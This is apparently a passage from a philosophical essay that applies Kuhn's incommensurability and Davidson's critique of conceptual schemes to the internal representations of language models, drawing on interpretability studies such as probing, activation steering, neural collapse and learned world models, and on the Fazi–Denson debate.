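*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) suggests that language models make some use of their learned categories. The researchers fitted simple mappings in the middle layers of four models from a thing to the category above it, such as from Osaka to Japan. For places, they fitted the mappings on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. With Llama 3.1 8B, the mappings found the right category for 72% of organisms and 93% of organisations. The researchers then subtracted the direction for the true category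 from the activation vectors and added the direction for another. This made the model prefer the new category in 57% of cases in both domains. One edit made the model place Silvassa in Japan instead of India, while another failed to make it classify LeBron James as a tennis player.

In one error that would have interested Kuhn, the maps placed the dolphin correctly among the cetaceans but gave "fish" instead of "mammal" at the next level up. Sakata and colleagues had kept only items that the model classified correctly when asked, so the fault is probably in the maps and not in how the model classifies dolphins. The error may still reflect the many similarities between texts about dolphins and texts about fish. The data give each item only one parent, so they could not show whether the model had a category that includes both dolphins and fish.

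### Overlapping features

A layer with just two units can hold both kinds of planet at once:

| Bodies | Ptolemaic unit | Copernican unit |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | +1 | +1 |
| Sun, Moon | +1 | −1 |
| Earth | −1 | +1 |

The two features overlap just as the two kinds do, and this overlap causes no problem in the layer. The no-overlap principle therefore cannot be a rule about directions in activation space, where features may overlap freely.

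Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, bases an account of concepts on such overlap. Each attribute, such as flying or hunting, is a direction with a cutoff, and a concept is the region where an item passes the cutoff for every attribute in its definition. Doves pass the cutoff for flying, wolves pass the one for hunting, and eagles pass both. "Bird" and "predator" can thus overlap in "bird of prey", though neither category contains the other. In three models, the directions scored about 82 to 83 out of 100 at recovering the attributes of animals, against about 45 for random directions. For events, they scored about 70. Another language model, GPT-4o, supplied the attributes and labels, so the scores partly measure agreement between models.

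The method has trouble with kinds that exclude each other. Nothing is both a carrot and a parsnip, but when Xiong looked for the overlap between the two, the top results were carrot, parsnip, radish and beet. The method takes the lower of the two concepts' scores on each attribute and ranks words by how well they fit the result, so it always returns something. It can represent carrots and parsnips as similar, and vegetables as a wider category, but it cannot represent that being a carrot rules out being a parsnip, which is the kind of exclusion Kuhn's principle is about.

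The principle might still hold for the categories a model uses for inference if it is narrowed to kinds with conflicting laws. "Bird" and "predator" could then overlap, but the Ptolemaic and Copernican categories of "planet" could not, because the first supports the continuation "Mars travels around the Earth" and the second "Mars travels around the Sun". For networks, the rule would be that two categories may not both govern the model's predictions about the same thing in the same context if those predictions conflict. A model could still store both categories and switch between them, as Kuhn's bilingual historian does.

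This would have to be found in a particular model, because nothing about how networks work guarantees it. A language model assigns probabilities, and it could put half on "Earth" and half on "Sun" without breaking down. To test the rule, researchers could strengthen each planet feature in turn and check whether a whole group of predictions changes together, including predictions about bodies that rarely appear in the model's training data. If the rule holds, strengthening one feature should also weaken the other's influence. Park and colleagues, Sakata and colleagues and Xiong tested whether models have categories, and in some cases whether those categories affect the next word, but not whether strengthening one category weakens another.

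### Discarded distinctions

Kuhn also held that a scheme limits which beliefs are possible. Suppose a layer has a single unit, which outputs +1 for each of the seven Ptolemaic planets and −1 for the Earth. Later layers that receive only this number cannot put Mars and the Sun in different kinds, because the number is the same for both.

If the unit outputs +1 for the seven Ptolemaic planets and −1 for the Earth, the best guess at whether a body is a Copernican planet is "yes" for either output. This is right for five of the seven bodies at +1 and for the Earth, or six of the eight in all, the same as answering "yes" every time without looking at the layer. Predicting the Ptolemaic kind from the Copernican one fails too. If the unit outputs +1 for the six Copernican planets and −1 for the Sun and the Moon, the best guess at whether a body is a Ptolemaic planet is again "yes" for either output,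 which is right for seven of the eight.

Identifying one of eight equally likely bodies takes 3 bits of information, and the Ptolemaic code preserves only about 0.54 of them. Shani and colleagues measure the same quantity when they count the bits a grouping preserves. A very compact code is compact because it discards differences, some of which another scheme may need.

If the layer has eight units, one for each body, so that Mars switches on only the Mars unit, a linear probe can recover the Copernican kind by giving a weight of +1 to the six Copernican planets and −1 to the Sun and the Moon. It can recover the Ptolemaic kind with different weights. A linear probe can reproduce all 2⁸ = 256 ways of labeling the eight bodies "yes" or "no" from this layer, or from any other in which the bodies' eight vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

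A probe that succeeds on a layer with a separate unit for each of eight bodies shows only that the layer keeps those bodies apart. If Uranus activates a ninth unit, fitting the probe to the original eight bodies gives no reason to choose one weight for that unit over another. The probe has learned only a list, which, like a translator's list of names, does not show how to classify a new case. Park and colleagues' test with held-out words is therefore better evidence about kinds than a probe's accuracy on the words used to fit it.

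Translation out of a layer therefore fails wherever the layer has discarded distinctions that the other scheme needs. This failure is more drastic than the one Kuhn described. Ptolemaic astronomers lacked a kind that the other scheme had, but they could tell Mars from the Sun and so could still list the kind's members. The one-unit layer doesn't allow even such a list, because it doesn't distinguish Mars from the Sun. Earlier layers may still distinguish them, so the failure doesn't necessarily extend to the whole network.

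Something very like the one-unit layer occurs in practice. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) examines classifiers that continue training after they have stopped making mistakes on their training examples. In the last layer, the differences between members of the same class become negligible, so every member ends up close to the class's mean. The paper calls this process neural collapse. The class means also spread out evenly, as far from one another as possible (*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, 2026).

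With K classes, this even arrangement gives every pair of class means a cosine of −1/(K − 1), measured from their common centre. For two classes the cosine is −1, so the means point in opposite directions, and a fully collapsed classifier for Ptolemaic planets would have the +1/−1 code. With ten classes every pair has a cosine of −1/9, so cats are as far from dogs as from trucks. Collapse can therefore remove the relations between kinds as well as the differences between their members, leaving a set of labels with no Kuhnian structure.

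Complete collapse is less common than the name suggests. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that an image classifier that collapses on its training pictures does not collapse on new ones. The paper also reports that stronger collapse in training can go with worse results on new pictures and new tasks, as one would expect if the network had discarded useful distinctions. Collapse occurs mainly in classifiers. Training a language model favors keeping Mars and the Sun distinct much more strongly, because different words tend to follow their names.

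### Built-in laws

Kuhn's two groups of physics students differed only in which law they could revise, so a network's accuracy on familiar cases cannot show whether it has a built-in law that it cannot revise. Vafa and colleagues' study of simulated orbits uses a more suitable method, which gives a network a few examples of a new task. Many rules always fit so few examples, so the rule the network learns shows what kind of rule it was already biased toward.

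Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of planetary positions. It predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then made 100 small datasets, each containing 100 examples of a different simple function of the quantities that determine an orbit in Newton's theory (the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They further trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset. If the original network had organised orbits by these quantities, the copies should have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. But the copies often gave different answers for similar states, and similar answers for very different states.

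The nonsensical force laws from the same study illustrate this. For one sample of solar systems, the best-fitting formula was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, which left out the distance between the bodies. For another sample, the formula put the distance inside a sine. Vafa and colleagues also fitted a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and its predictions led to Newton's law in every sample. So the forces contained enough information to find the law.

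A student with a built-in law would have applied it to every sample, but the network applied neither Newton's law nor any other stable relation between force, mass and distance. This counts against the network having a built-in law of gravity, although the way it received its coordinates may partly explain the result. As Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, researchers must also propose a set of quantities before they can test for it. The method could therefore miss a network organised around quantities that nobody has thought of.

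For the board game Othello, they did find an alternative organisation. They trained networks to predict moves from records of games, and the networks' top choices were legal about 90% of the time. On new tasks, though, the networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. One transformer's score on a measure of whether a network distinguishes different boards, which runs from 0 for an uninformative network to 1, fell from 0.84 before training on the game to 0.62 afterwards.

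These groups of boards are the closest the study comes to finding kinds of the network's own, because they shape what it infers in new tasks. But each board has exactly one set of legal moves, so the groups contain whole boards and do not cut across the human kinds. Kuhn's principle allows this sort of containment. A fixed manual could translate a description of a board into the network's group, but not the group back into a single board.

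The groups also don't necessarily mean that the network has discarded the boards, since the probes that Lee and colleagues describe recovered the board almost perfectly from another Othello network. A network can preserve a distinction that a probe can find and still not use it when learning something new.

To test Kuhn's idea more closely, researchers could train one network in which mass first appears through inertia and another in which it first appears through gravity, until both predicted the same motions equally well. They could then give both networks the anomalous motion of the Moon's perigee and see which law each changed to fit it. If the first network kept F = ma and altered the law of gravity, while the second did the reverse, the order of learning would have determined which law each network held fixed.

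## Davidson's argument that rival schemes make no sense

Kuhn assumed that two groups of people can have different conceptual schemes. The American philosopher Donald Davidson denied that this makes sense. He made his case in a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association in December 1973, published as *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974). Davidson granted that scientific revolutions can be dramatic and that some languages easily express what others express only with difficulty. But people explain all these examples in a single language, and he thought that once they had done so, the examples no longer supported the idea that some minds cannot understand one another.

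The argument has ten steps:

1. Conceptual schemes go with languages. Two people have different schemes only if nobody can translate between their languages.
2. Translation might fail completely or only in part.
3. A completely untranslatable language makes sense only if something other than translation could mark it as a language.
4. The candidates are that a language organises the world or experience, or that it fits them.
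5. Organising requires objects that both languages pick out, and therefore a good deal of successful translation.
6. Fitting all the evidence is the same as being true, and nobody understands truth apart from translation.
7. So a complete failure of translation makes no sense.
8. Where translation fails only in part, an interpreter has to assume broad agreement in belief to understand the speaker at all.
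9. No evidence then forces the interpreter to blame a remaining difference on concepts and not on beliefs.
10. So a partial failure of translation gives no solid meaning to a difference of scheme either.

Steps 3 to 7 concern only languages that nobody can translate at all. Kuhn's late view is about a few connected kind terms in languages that otherwise match, so all five steps could be correct without undermining it. A defender of his view still has to answer the first step and the last three.

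### Step 1: schemes and languages

Davidson equates a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that can be translated into one another, since French and English speakers may share a scheme. If schemes were separate from languages, he says, the problem would be "needlessly doubled", because we would have to imagine a mind with its own categories using a language with its own structure, and ask which took priority.

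Kuhn's later definition of a scheme as a mental module, older than language and present in animals, still separates schemes from language. It looks like a deliberate answer to Davidson, since Kuhn puts the words "very notion" in quotation marks and denies that a scheme is a set of beliefs. The definition also need not give anyone two sets of categories. Someone who learns a kind term either acquires the kind along with the word or, like Carey's preschoolers, attaches the word to a kind they already have, and ends up with one set either way. The question of which set a person follows would arise only if their words and perception sorted things differently, and their behaviour might well answer it.

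The module helps Kuhn less than it seems to, however, because he still needs translation to fail in the cases of Aristotle and Ptolemy. His evidence about them comes from texts, and he defines incommensurability as a failure of translation.

Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, argues that Davidson refuted only a Quinean version of the idea of a conceptual scheme, in which a new scheme makes some old truths false and some old falsehoods true. Wang thinks that rival schemes differ in which sentences are candidates for truth. Wang also argues that a scheme is not a language, since nobody thinks that all speakers of Chinese share a scheme just because they speak Chinese. It is also not the set of sentences that a scientific community holds true, because a scheme shapes beliefs and only the beliefs can be true or false.

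Wang's main example is a traditional Chinese physician who says that an excess of yin in the spleen makes it painful. According to Wang, a Western physician would not call the statement false but would be unable to say what could make it true or false. But a Western physician who learned what yin is supposed to be might well decide that there is no such thing and call the diagnosis false. The claim that a scheme is not a set of sentences does not depend on this example, however. A classification of heavenly bodies determines which statements about planets people can make, but not which of them are true.

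*In defence of a Dogma* (2004) also criticises Davidson's inference from "there are no untranslatable languages" to "there are no alternative schemes". It uses his own work to construct counterexamples and traces the inference to an equivocation.

Davidson is more convincing when he denies that new words amount to a new scheme. He imagines being a Minister of Scientific Language who orders people to talk about bodily states instead of thoughts and emotions. They might obey and use the new phrases exactly as they had used the old ones. Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, gives an example of a difference that a dictionary can remove. "China has over one billion people" is true in American English but false in traditional British English, where a billion is a million million. Davidson suspects that Kuhn's scientists, too, may be "only words apart".

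### Step 2: describing old science in modern English

Before his main argument, Davidson questions the idea of rival points of view. He says they make sense only if there is a common coordinate system on which to plot them, but such a system seems to show that they are comparable after all. He also remarks that Kuhn brilliantly describes the science before a revolution using the language that came after it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the charge more bluntly in 1981, calling it totally incoherent to say that Galileo's notions are incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length.

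Sankey (1990), in *In defence of untranslatability*, replies that the charge works only if the historian explains the old terms in the same language that supposedly cannot express them. Kuhn claims only that Ptolemaic terms do not translate into the vocabulary of Copernican astronomy, and a historian can discuss both vocabularies in the rest of English. Similarly, Feyerabend explained in English the word "impetus", which an older physics attributed to moving projectiles, and then argued that nobody could define it from the principles of Newton's mechanics.

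Kuhn can also accept the demand for common coordinates. Both astronomies have names for Mars, the Sun and the Earth, so anyone can compare their two categories of planet by listing the bodies in each. Davidson's remark is a problem only for total incommensurability, the claim that two schemes can differ so much that nobody can compare them.

Sankey's reply leaves a difficulty. Modern English contains the Ptolemaic sense of "planet" only because historians learned it and taught it to their readers. Kuhn described his own work as learning the old language with great effort and then trying to convey what he had understood, as Kindi (2017) recounts in *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation*. If teaching English speakers a word makes it part of English, then anything they can learn can be translated into English.

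Sankey answers that changing a language differs from translating into it, but also concedes that the boundaries between languages are fluid and arbitrary. He therefore needs a reason to keep the historian's "planet" separate from the modern astronomer's. Kuhn's reason is that the two terms carry conflicting expectations about Mars.

### Step 3: recognising a language

A short argument against untranslatable languages is that any evidence that we cannot interpret an activity is also evidence that it is not speech. Davidson believed this but wanted to argue for it rather than simply assert it. He supported it by pointing out how closely speech depends on belief. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intend to present themselves as believing it, and it seems unlikely that we could attribute so specific a belief to them without translating their words.

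Sankey points out that people recognise codes before they break them, and fragments of dead languages before anyone can read them. Travellers can tell that local people are talking without understanding a word. These examples show that we can have evidence that something is a language without being able to translate it. They give weaker support to the idea of a language that nobody could ever translate, since a codebreaker usually expects to find a solution.

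Kuhn and Feyerabend questioned whether understanding requires translation. In a passage Sankey quotes from *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn leaves open whether an interpreter who has learned a new language can translate it into their own. Feyerabend wrote in 1987 that people can learn a language from scratch, as children do, without going through their native tongue. Sankey adds that if understanding a language required translating it into an earlier one, nobody could learn a first language.

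According to Melogno (2020), Kuhn introduced the distinction between interpreting and translating partly to answer Davidson and Putnam. In doing so, he reversed his earlier position. Kindi notes that in 1970 Kuhn had advised scientists on opposite sides of a revolution to become translators, hoping that translation would reduce the problems of incommensurability.

The reply refutes the assumption that one must translate people's words to know what they believe. A historian fluent in Ptolemaic astronomy can attribute beliefs to its followers in their own terms. Kuhn never denied that someone must be able to understand the language.

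Davidson also considers a gradual route to an untranslatable language. Suppose English speakers can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. This could not happen if the translations were perfect, because someone could translate Plutonian into English through Saturnian. So some translations must lose something. If every step in a longer chain lost a tenth of the sentences that reached it, fewer than half would remain after seven steps (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

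Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating Plutonian. If the Saturnian told us so, he says, we would begin to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian correctly. This doubt makes the Saturnian's word weak evidence for an untranslatable language, but does not show that no such language could exist. An English speaker who had grown up on Pluto would not need to rely on the Saturnian.

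### Steps 4 and 5: organising

Anyone who believes in untranslatable languages needs some account, other than translatability, of what makes them languages. Davidson thinks that people have relied on a contrast between scheme and content, in which the scheme organises neutral content, either the world itself or the stream of experience. He calls this contrast the third dogma of empiricism. Quine had already rejected two others: a sharp division between sentences true by meaning alone and sentences that also depend on the facts, and the idea that each sentence can be tested against experience on its own.

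Organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it. Someone told to organise the closet but not its contents would not know what to do. Similarly, a language can organise the world or experience only if the world or experience already contains things to arrange, such as mountains or stubbed toes. If two languages arrange the same things, their speakers can already translate a good deal.

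While making this objection, Davidson concedes most of what Kuhn's local version needs. He allows that one language may have a predicate that matches no predicate in another, and adds, "We can be clear about breakdowns in translation when they are local enough". His condition is that both languages refer to the same objects. The two astronomies largely meet this condition, since both refer to Mars and the Sun but group them differently.

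Sankey has two objections even to the argument against total failure. Davidson assumes that an outsider could discover how a language sorts things only by translating it, which is the point in dispute. He also infers that because there is no test for an untranslatable language, the idea of one is meaningless. Both objections seem right, although Kuhn does not need them.

Wang defends the distinction between scheme and content by dropping the requirement that the content be neutral. The content can be ordinary experience of trees, rivers and people, which already involves concepts. For example, two cultures may see the same colour samples and sort them differently. The philosopher Richard Rorty had objected that anyone who describes the content already speaks from within some theory. Wang accepts this but replies that two schemes need only share a content, which need not be neutral between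 all possible schemes. This seems enough for Kuhn's purposes. Followers of Ptolemy and of Copernicus could point to the same light in the sky and agree that it was Mars, even if a third astronomy would describe it differently.

Goldberg notes that a scheme may relate to its content in ways other than organising or fitting it, in which case Davidson's argument against total failure of translation is incomplete. But Goldberg also points out that Davidson does not need this argument, because if nobody could judge that part of a language is untranslatable, nobody could judge that all of it is.

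### Step 6: fitting and truth

A theory fits experience if the evidence supports it. Davidson counts all possible evidence, past, present and future, and holds that a theory that fits all of it is simply true. A scheme different from ours would then be "largely true but not translatable".

To show that this makes no sense, Davidson uses a test that the logician Alfred Tarski proposed for theories of truth. The theory must yield a statement like this one, adapted from Goldberg, for every sentence of a language: "La nieve es blanca" is true in Spanish if and only if snow is white. The words after "if and only if" translate the quoted sentence, and nobody could supply them for an untranslatable sentence. Davidson concludes that we have no grasp of truth that would let us call such a sentence true.

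Sankey first replies that scientific theories rarely, if ever, fit all the evidence. The phlogiston theory and the oxygen theory that replaced it were both partly false, so calling them incommensurable does not mean saying that both are true. But as Sankey admits, this does not settle the matter. Normally either a sentence or its denial is true, so a language with untranslatable sentences would contain untranslatable truths.

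Sankey therefore also attacks the link between truth and translation. Imagine a linguist who has learned a language called Alien that does not translate into English. The linguist notices that speakers can attach a predicate, T, to the name of any sentence, and that they may assert the result exactly when they may assert the original sentence. The English word "true" works the same way, so the linguist can recognise T as the Alien word for "true" without translating the sentences it applies to.

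The example makes it plausible that people understand truth in general, not just truth in their own language. Davidson's concession that translation can fail locally also counts against him. If one sentence of an otherwise translatable language can't be translated, it or its denial should still be true, but on his account we couldn't make sense of saying so.

### Step 8: the principle of charity

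Partial failure of translation is the case that matters for Kuhn. Davidson's argument about it starts from the fact that an interpreter can't work out what a speaker's words mean without knowing what the speaker believes, or work out the beliefs without knowing what the words mean. At first the interpreter knows only which sentences the speaker accepts as true.

Davidson illustrates this with ketches and yawls, two similar types of sailing boat that differ in the position of the smaller mast. A ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The friend may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or may use the word "yawl" differently. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely.

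An interpreter of an unknown language has to do this everywhere. As far as possible, the interpreter assigns each sentence truth conditions that the interpreter believes hold just when the speaker accepts the sentence. Philosophers call this policy the principle of charity. Goldberg shows why the interpreter needs it. "La nieve es blanca" is true if and only if snow is white, but since snow is white and grass is green, it is also correct, strictly speaking, that the sentence is true if and only if grass is green. If Spanish speakers say the sentence when they are looking at white snow, the principle gives the interpreter a reason to choose the condition about snow.

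Davidson regards charity as a condition of understanding anyone, though it leaves room for errors that the interpreter can explain. Sankey objects that a learner can be charitable within the new language, without translating it. Sankey also argues that interpreters should not assume scientific theories are mostly true, since many past theories were badly wrong. Both points are fair, but the local version does not require anyone to give up charity. A modern reader can disagree with Ptolemy about everything that depends on the word "planet" and still agree with him about plenty of other things, such as the weather, the names of the stars and where Mars was on a given night.

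The word "planet" shows how charity would work in a scientific case. A Ptolemaic astronomer accepts "The Sun is a planet" and "The Earth is not a planet". Both sentences are false if "planet" has its modern meaning, but true if it means a body that changes its place among the stars as seen from the Earth. So charity favours the view that the astronomer means something different by "planet" than we do, as Kuhn would want.

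But the charitable interpreter has also found a modern English phrase for the old word "planet". "Planets travel around the Earth" becomes "The bodies that wander among the stars travel around the Earth", which is false but intelligible. Unlike a list of names, the phrase also covers Uranus. Kuhn would reply that the phrase omits part of the old word's meaning, which also marked the wanderers as a single kind whose members travel around the Earth. Davidson could treat this as a false belief about the wanderers rather than part of the word's meaning.

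Kindi offers a more relaxed view of such cases, drawn from Kuhn's own work. If a concept is a series of uses that people keep extending, a translator extends the series once more, into another language. No manual can do this, but someone fluent in both languages can look for a good solution each time, as translators do with jokes. The two vocabularies would still not match, but nobody would have to call translation impossible. This view gives up Kuhn's strict standard of translation but keeps the mismatch between kinds, which he set out to explain.

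### Step 9: different concepts or different beliefs

Davidson holds that no principle or evidence can force us to attribute a difference to people's concepts rather than their beliefs. This is the strongest part of his case against Kuhn's late view, because it applies however much the two sides share. The repaired no-overlap principle is also vulnerable to it, because that principle makes a clash between kinds depend on what people expect of each kind's members.

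Kuhn's thought experiment about physics students suggests an answer. The two groups accept the same laws and measurements but differ in which law they are prepared to give up. An interpreter who recorded only which sentences they held true would miss this difference. Davidson restricts the evidence in this way just for the sake of discussion, and mentions that a fuller theory would include other attitudes, such as wondering whether something is true. Kuhn needs this broader evidence, about what people are willing to question.

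Davidson could still say that the students have the same concepts and differ only in which laws they hold more firmly. Kuhn would then need a difference that firmness does not explain, and the best candidate is that changing how one kind term is used forces changes in other terms and beliefs. A person can correct the length of the Martian year without changing anything else, however stubbornly they believed the wrong figure, but anyone who starts to count the Earth as a planet in Copernicus's sense must also reclassify the Sun and the Moon and stop expecting planets to travel around the Earth.

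Wang accepts that how far a change spreads is a matter of degree. Wang borrows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's image of a worldview as a river. The bed guides the water, the water slowly reshapes the bed, and no sharp boundary separates them. Some sentences play the largest part in organising a person's beliefs, and people can give these up, but do so last. Wang argues that without some distinction of this kind, nobody could tell whether two supposed schemes contain different concepts or just different beliefs.

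Davidson seems to be right that there is no sharp line between having different schemes and having different opinions. It doesn't follow that there is no difference, but Kuhn has to accept that in borderline cases there may be no fact about which of the two applies.

### One scheme or none

Davidson argues that if nobody can make sense of schemes differing, nobody can make sense of their being the same either, so he does not conclude that all speakers share one scheme. He compares people who believe in only one scheme to monotheists, who still have a religion, because they still accept the idea of a scheme. Goldberg finds Davidson's position unconvincing because, if Davidson has shown that all languages translate into one another, then by his own definition they make up a single scheme.

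Davidson later answered that even talk of a single scheme is misleading, because we have no idea what a second one would be. Goldberg replies that we don't need a second scheme for contrast. We can contrast the set of all languages with noises that are not language, just as we can speak of the set of all possible worlds without there being a second such set. If Goldberg is right, the idea of a scheme could survive even if Davidson's reasoning about translation were sound. But that reasoning would still rule out Kuhn's claim that Copernicus and Ptolemy had different schemes, because the claim requires the change in "planet" to be more than a change of opinion.

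## Whether Davidson's argument applies to a language model

Davidson's interpreter tries to understand a person, who certainly has beliefs. A language model produces sentences that people understand easily, but whether it believes any of them is far from certain. The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi and the media theorist Shane Denson have debated whether such a model has a world of its own, and Denson used Davidson's argument to deny that it does.

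The debate began with networks that recognise images or play games. In *Beyond Human*, Fazi (2021) describes a network that learns to recognise handwritten zeros. A person might see a zero as an upright oval, but the network detects complex patterns of lighter and darker pixels that nobody would have thought to look for. Her other example is AlphaGo Zero, which mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, without records of human games. She concludes that human and machine abstractions are incommensurable and cannot be "compared by a common standard", because people and machines have no experience in common. Researchers who try to explain a network by translating its workings into human terms may therefore find nothing to translate.

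Kuhn would not have counted the example of the handwritten zeros as a difference in conceptual scheme. His birdwatchers can recognise ducks by different features and still share a lexicon, and the network and the person agree about which marks are zeros. AlphaGo Zero is a better example because it might group positions in ways that cut across human players' groups, but Fazi does not identify any such groups. She also says she wants a more radical notion of incommensurability than Kuhn's.

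Fazi (2024) argues in *The computational search for unity* that a language model builds a representational reality from the relations among its vectors, even if it is trained only on text. Such a model can connect the English word "sea" with the Italian "mare", but not with childhood summers by the Mediterranean. Fazi calls the reality it builds "a world", as opposed to "the world".

### Hallucinations and a shared world

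Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, agrees with Fazi that language models produce genuine language. But he thinks a self-enclosed world inside the model would be a conceptual scheme of the sort Davidson rejected. His first argument is about hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models sometimes produce. If a model outputs "Mars has three moons", a reader can call this an error (Mars has two) only by assuming that the sentence is about Mars and its moons rather than some other world.

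Denson admits that this everyday assumption proves little, because the dispute is about whether the model shares our world. He therefore adds Davidson's argument against a total failure of translation, and concludes that readers who recognise an output as language must assume a common world.

This shows at most that the model's sentences are largely about things the reader also recognises. The model might still sort those things into different kinds from the reader's. For example, a model trained on Ptolemaic texts could output "The Sun is a planet". A modern reader might be wrong to call this a hallucination, because the sentence is true in the Ptolemaic sense of "planet".

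In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, a reply in the same journal issue, Fazi denies that hallucinations point to a shared world. She argues that an output is plausible or false only for the people who read it. The model continues text in a probable way and shares only tokens with its readers.

But something can be an error without anyone noticing it. If a thermometer reads 30 degrees in a room at 20 degrees, the reading is wrong because the thermometer's function is to measure temperature. A warm stone has no such function, so it isn't wrong about anything. Fazi is therefore right only if nothing inside a language model has the function of tracking the world, and whether anything does depends on how people train and use the model.

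### Turning text into vectors

Denson's second argument is that computing a vector from a sentence is not translation. Denson adds that nobody expects a computer's voltages or a brain's electrochemical activity to be proficient in a language. If the vectors could never have been translated into our language, the lack of a translation is not evidence that they are an alien language with a rival conceptual scheme.

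Denson is right that a vector is not a foreign sentence. But his conclusion depends on tying schemes to languages, as Davidson did but Kuhn, in his later work, did not. If a scheme can exist without language, vectors could carry one, as a brain can. Nobody can translate a four-year-old's brain activity, yet Carey had good evidence that young children group living things differently from adults. Researchers can ask in the same way which things a network groups together, and whether any of its groups partly overlaps a kind that humans recognize.

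Fazi replies that Davidson wrongly equated interpretation with translation, and that incommensurable things can still be compared. She points out that Kuhn came to see incommensurability as local. This is a fair defence of Kuhn but not of her own claim, which is not local. If human and machine concepts are incommensurable because humans and machines lack shared experience, then all of those concepts should be affected, and it is hard to see where a comparison could start.

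Fazi counts three worlds: the machine's, the human one and a shared one. She compares this to meeting aliens, who would approach us from their own world and have to build a common space with us. Denson counts only one world, which models reach indirectly through the people whose writing they learn from.

This disagreement is partly verbal. We could say that Ptolemy and Copernicus lived in two worlds with a shared sky, or in one world that they classified differently, without changing which bodies each of them called planets. But Fazi's shared world has to contain objects such as Mars and the Sun before any comparison can begin, and if it does, Denson has most of what he wanted.

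### Output and internal states

Denson and Fazi are also talking about different things. Denson finds the sentences a model produces commensurable with his own, whatever happens inside the model, while Fazi's "world within" consists of vectors. Both could be right, because fluent output does not determine how a network arranges things internally.

The invented Ptolemaic network from earlier shows why. A later unit in that network might subtract the second number in each vector from the first. Now suppose we insert a step that replaces each vector (x, y) with (10(x + y), y), and change the later unit so that it takes a tenth of the first number and subtracts twice the second:

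| Body | Old vector | Old result | New vector | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | (4, 1) | 4 − 1 = 3 | (50, 1) | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Sun | (4, 2) | 4 − 2 = 2 | (60, 2) | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Earth | (0, 5) | 0 − 5 = −5 | (50, 5) | 5 − 10 = −5 |

The results are the same for every body. Any other unit that takes input from the layer can compensate in the same way, so the two networks would produce the same sentences. But the distances have changed. Mars was much closer to the Sun than to the Earth, and it is now about 10 from the Sun and 4 from the Earth.

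The later unit still groups Mars with the Sun and apart from the Earth, so the new network has not become Copernican. The distances in a layer are therefore not enough to make a scheme, because the scheme depends on which grouping the rest of the network uses.

A network could also group things differently from the way its sentences do. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines a model continuing a text by someone bad at geography. The model might first compute the correct capital of a country and then replace it with a likely mistake. Similarly, a model could imitate a Ptolemaic author perfectly while using Copernican kinds at an intermediate step.

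### What access to the weights adds

Davidson's interpreter has only a speaker's behaviour as evidence. Someone studying a language model can also inspect every weight and activation, change any of them and run the model again.

In one respect, though, the researcher has less evidence. Denson points out that people interpret a model's sentences without supposing that it holds anything true. He thinks they can do this because the beliefs of the people who wrote the training text shape the output as a whole, even though no single sentence inherits a particular belief.

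Measuring the model's confidence does not clearly solve the problem. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that all three main methods are unreliable: asking the model how sure it is, checking how often it repeats an answer, and using the probabilities it gives to tokens. The problem with the last method is that a token is not a proposition. A model might give "Warsaw" a low probability as the next token only because its answer is likely to begin with "The".

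A network's weights also need interpretation. *Beyond Pattern Matching* uses a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr to argue that knowing how a system physically works does not determine which procedure it follows, and knowing the procedure does not determine what task it performs. Researchers also need examples they have already labelled to train a probe, so they bring their own kinds to the interpretation from the start, much as an interpreter brings their own beliefs under the principle of charity.

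Access to the model helps answer Davidson's strongest point against Kuhn, that no evidence can force an interpreter to attribute a difference to concepts rather than beliefs. Millière and Buckner describe a way to find the cause of a model's error. Suppose a model follows a singular subject with a plural verb. Researchers check whether a probe classifies the subject as plural, then shift the activations towards "singular" without changing the other information. If the model now predicts a singular verb, it had probably misrepresented the subject as plural.

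A similar experiment could show how far a correction spreads, which was the most promising way to tell a difference of kind from a difference of belief. Researchers could train the model a little further on "The Sun is not a planet" and see whether it also stopped treating the Moon as a planet and began to treat the Earth as one. A list of the sentences the model accepts does not provide this evidence.

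### Truth as coherence

In her reply to Denson, Fazi makes the bolder claim that, for the model, its outputs are "true insofar as coherent with its encodings of representations". This would give the model a standard of truth that does not depend on anything outside the model.

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) offers some support for separating meaning from reference. It points out that people understand words such as "justice", which have no clear referent, and can think of an "aphid-sized accordion", which does not exist. But this argument is about meaning, not truth. People who understand the phrase also know that the sentence "There is an aphid-sized accordion on the table" is false.

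The coherence standard has two further problems. First, a model computes all its outputs from its encodings, so Fazi needs to explain how any output could fail to cohere with them. If none could, every output would be true, and calling one "true" would not distinguish it from any other. Second, even if some could, a Ptolemaic model and a Copernican one might each be perfectly coherent. "The Earth stands still" would then be true for one and false for the other, which is very close to the relativism that Fazi says she rejects.

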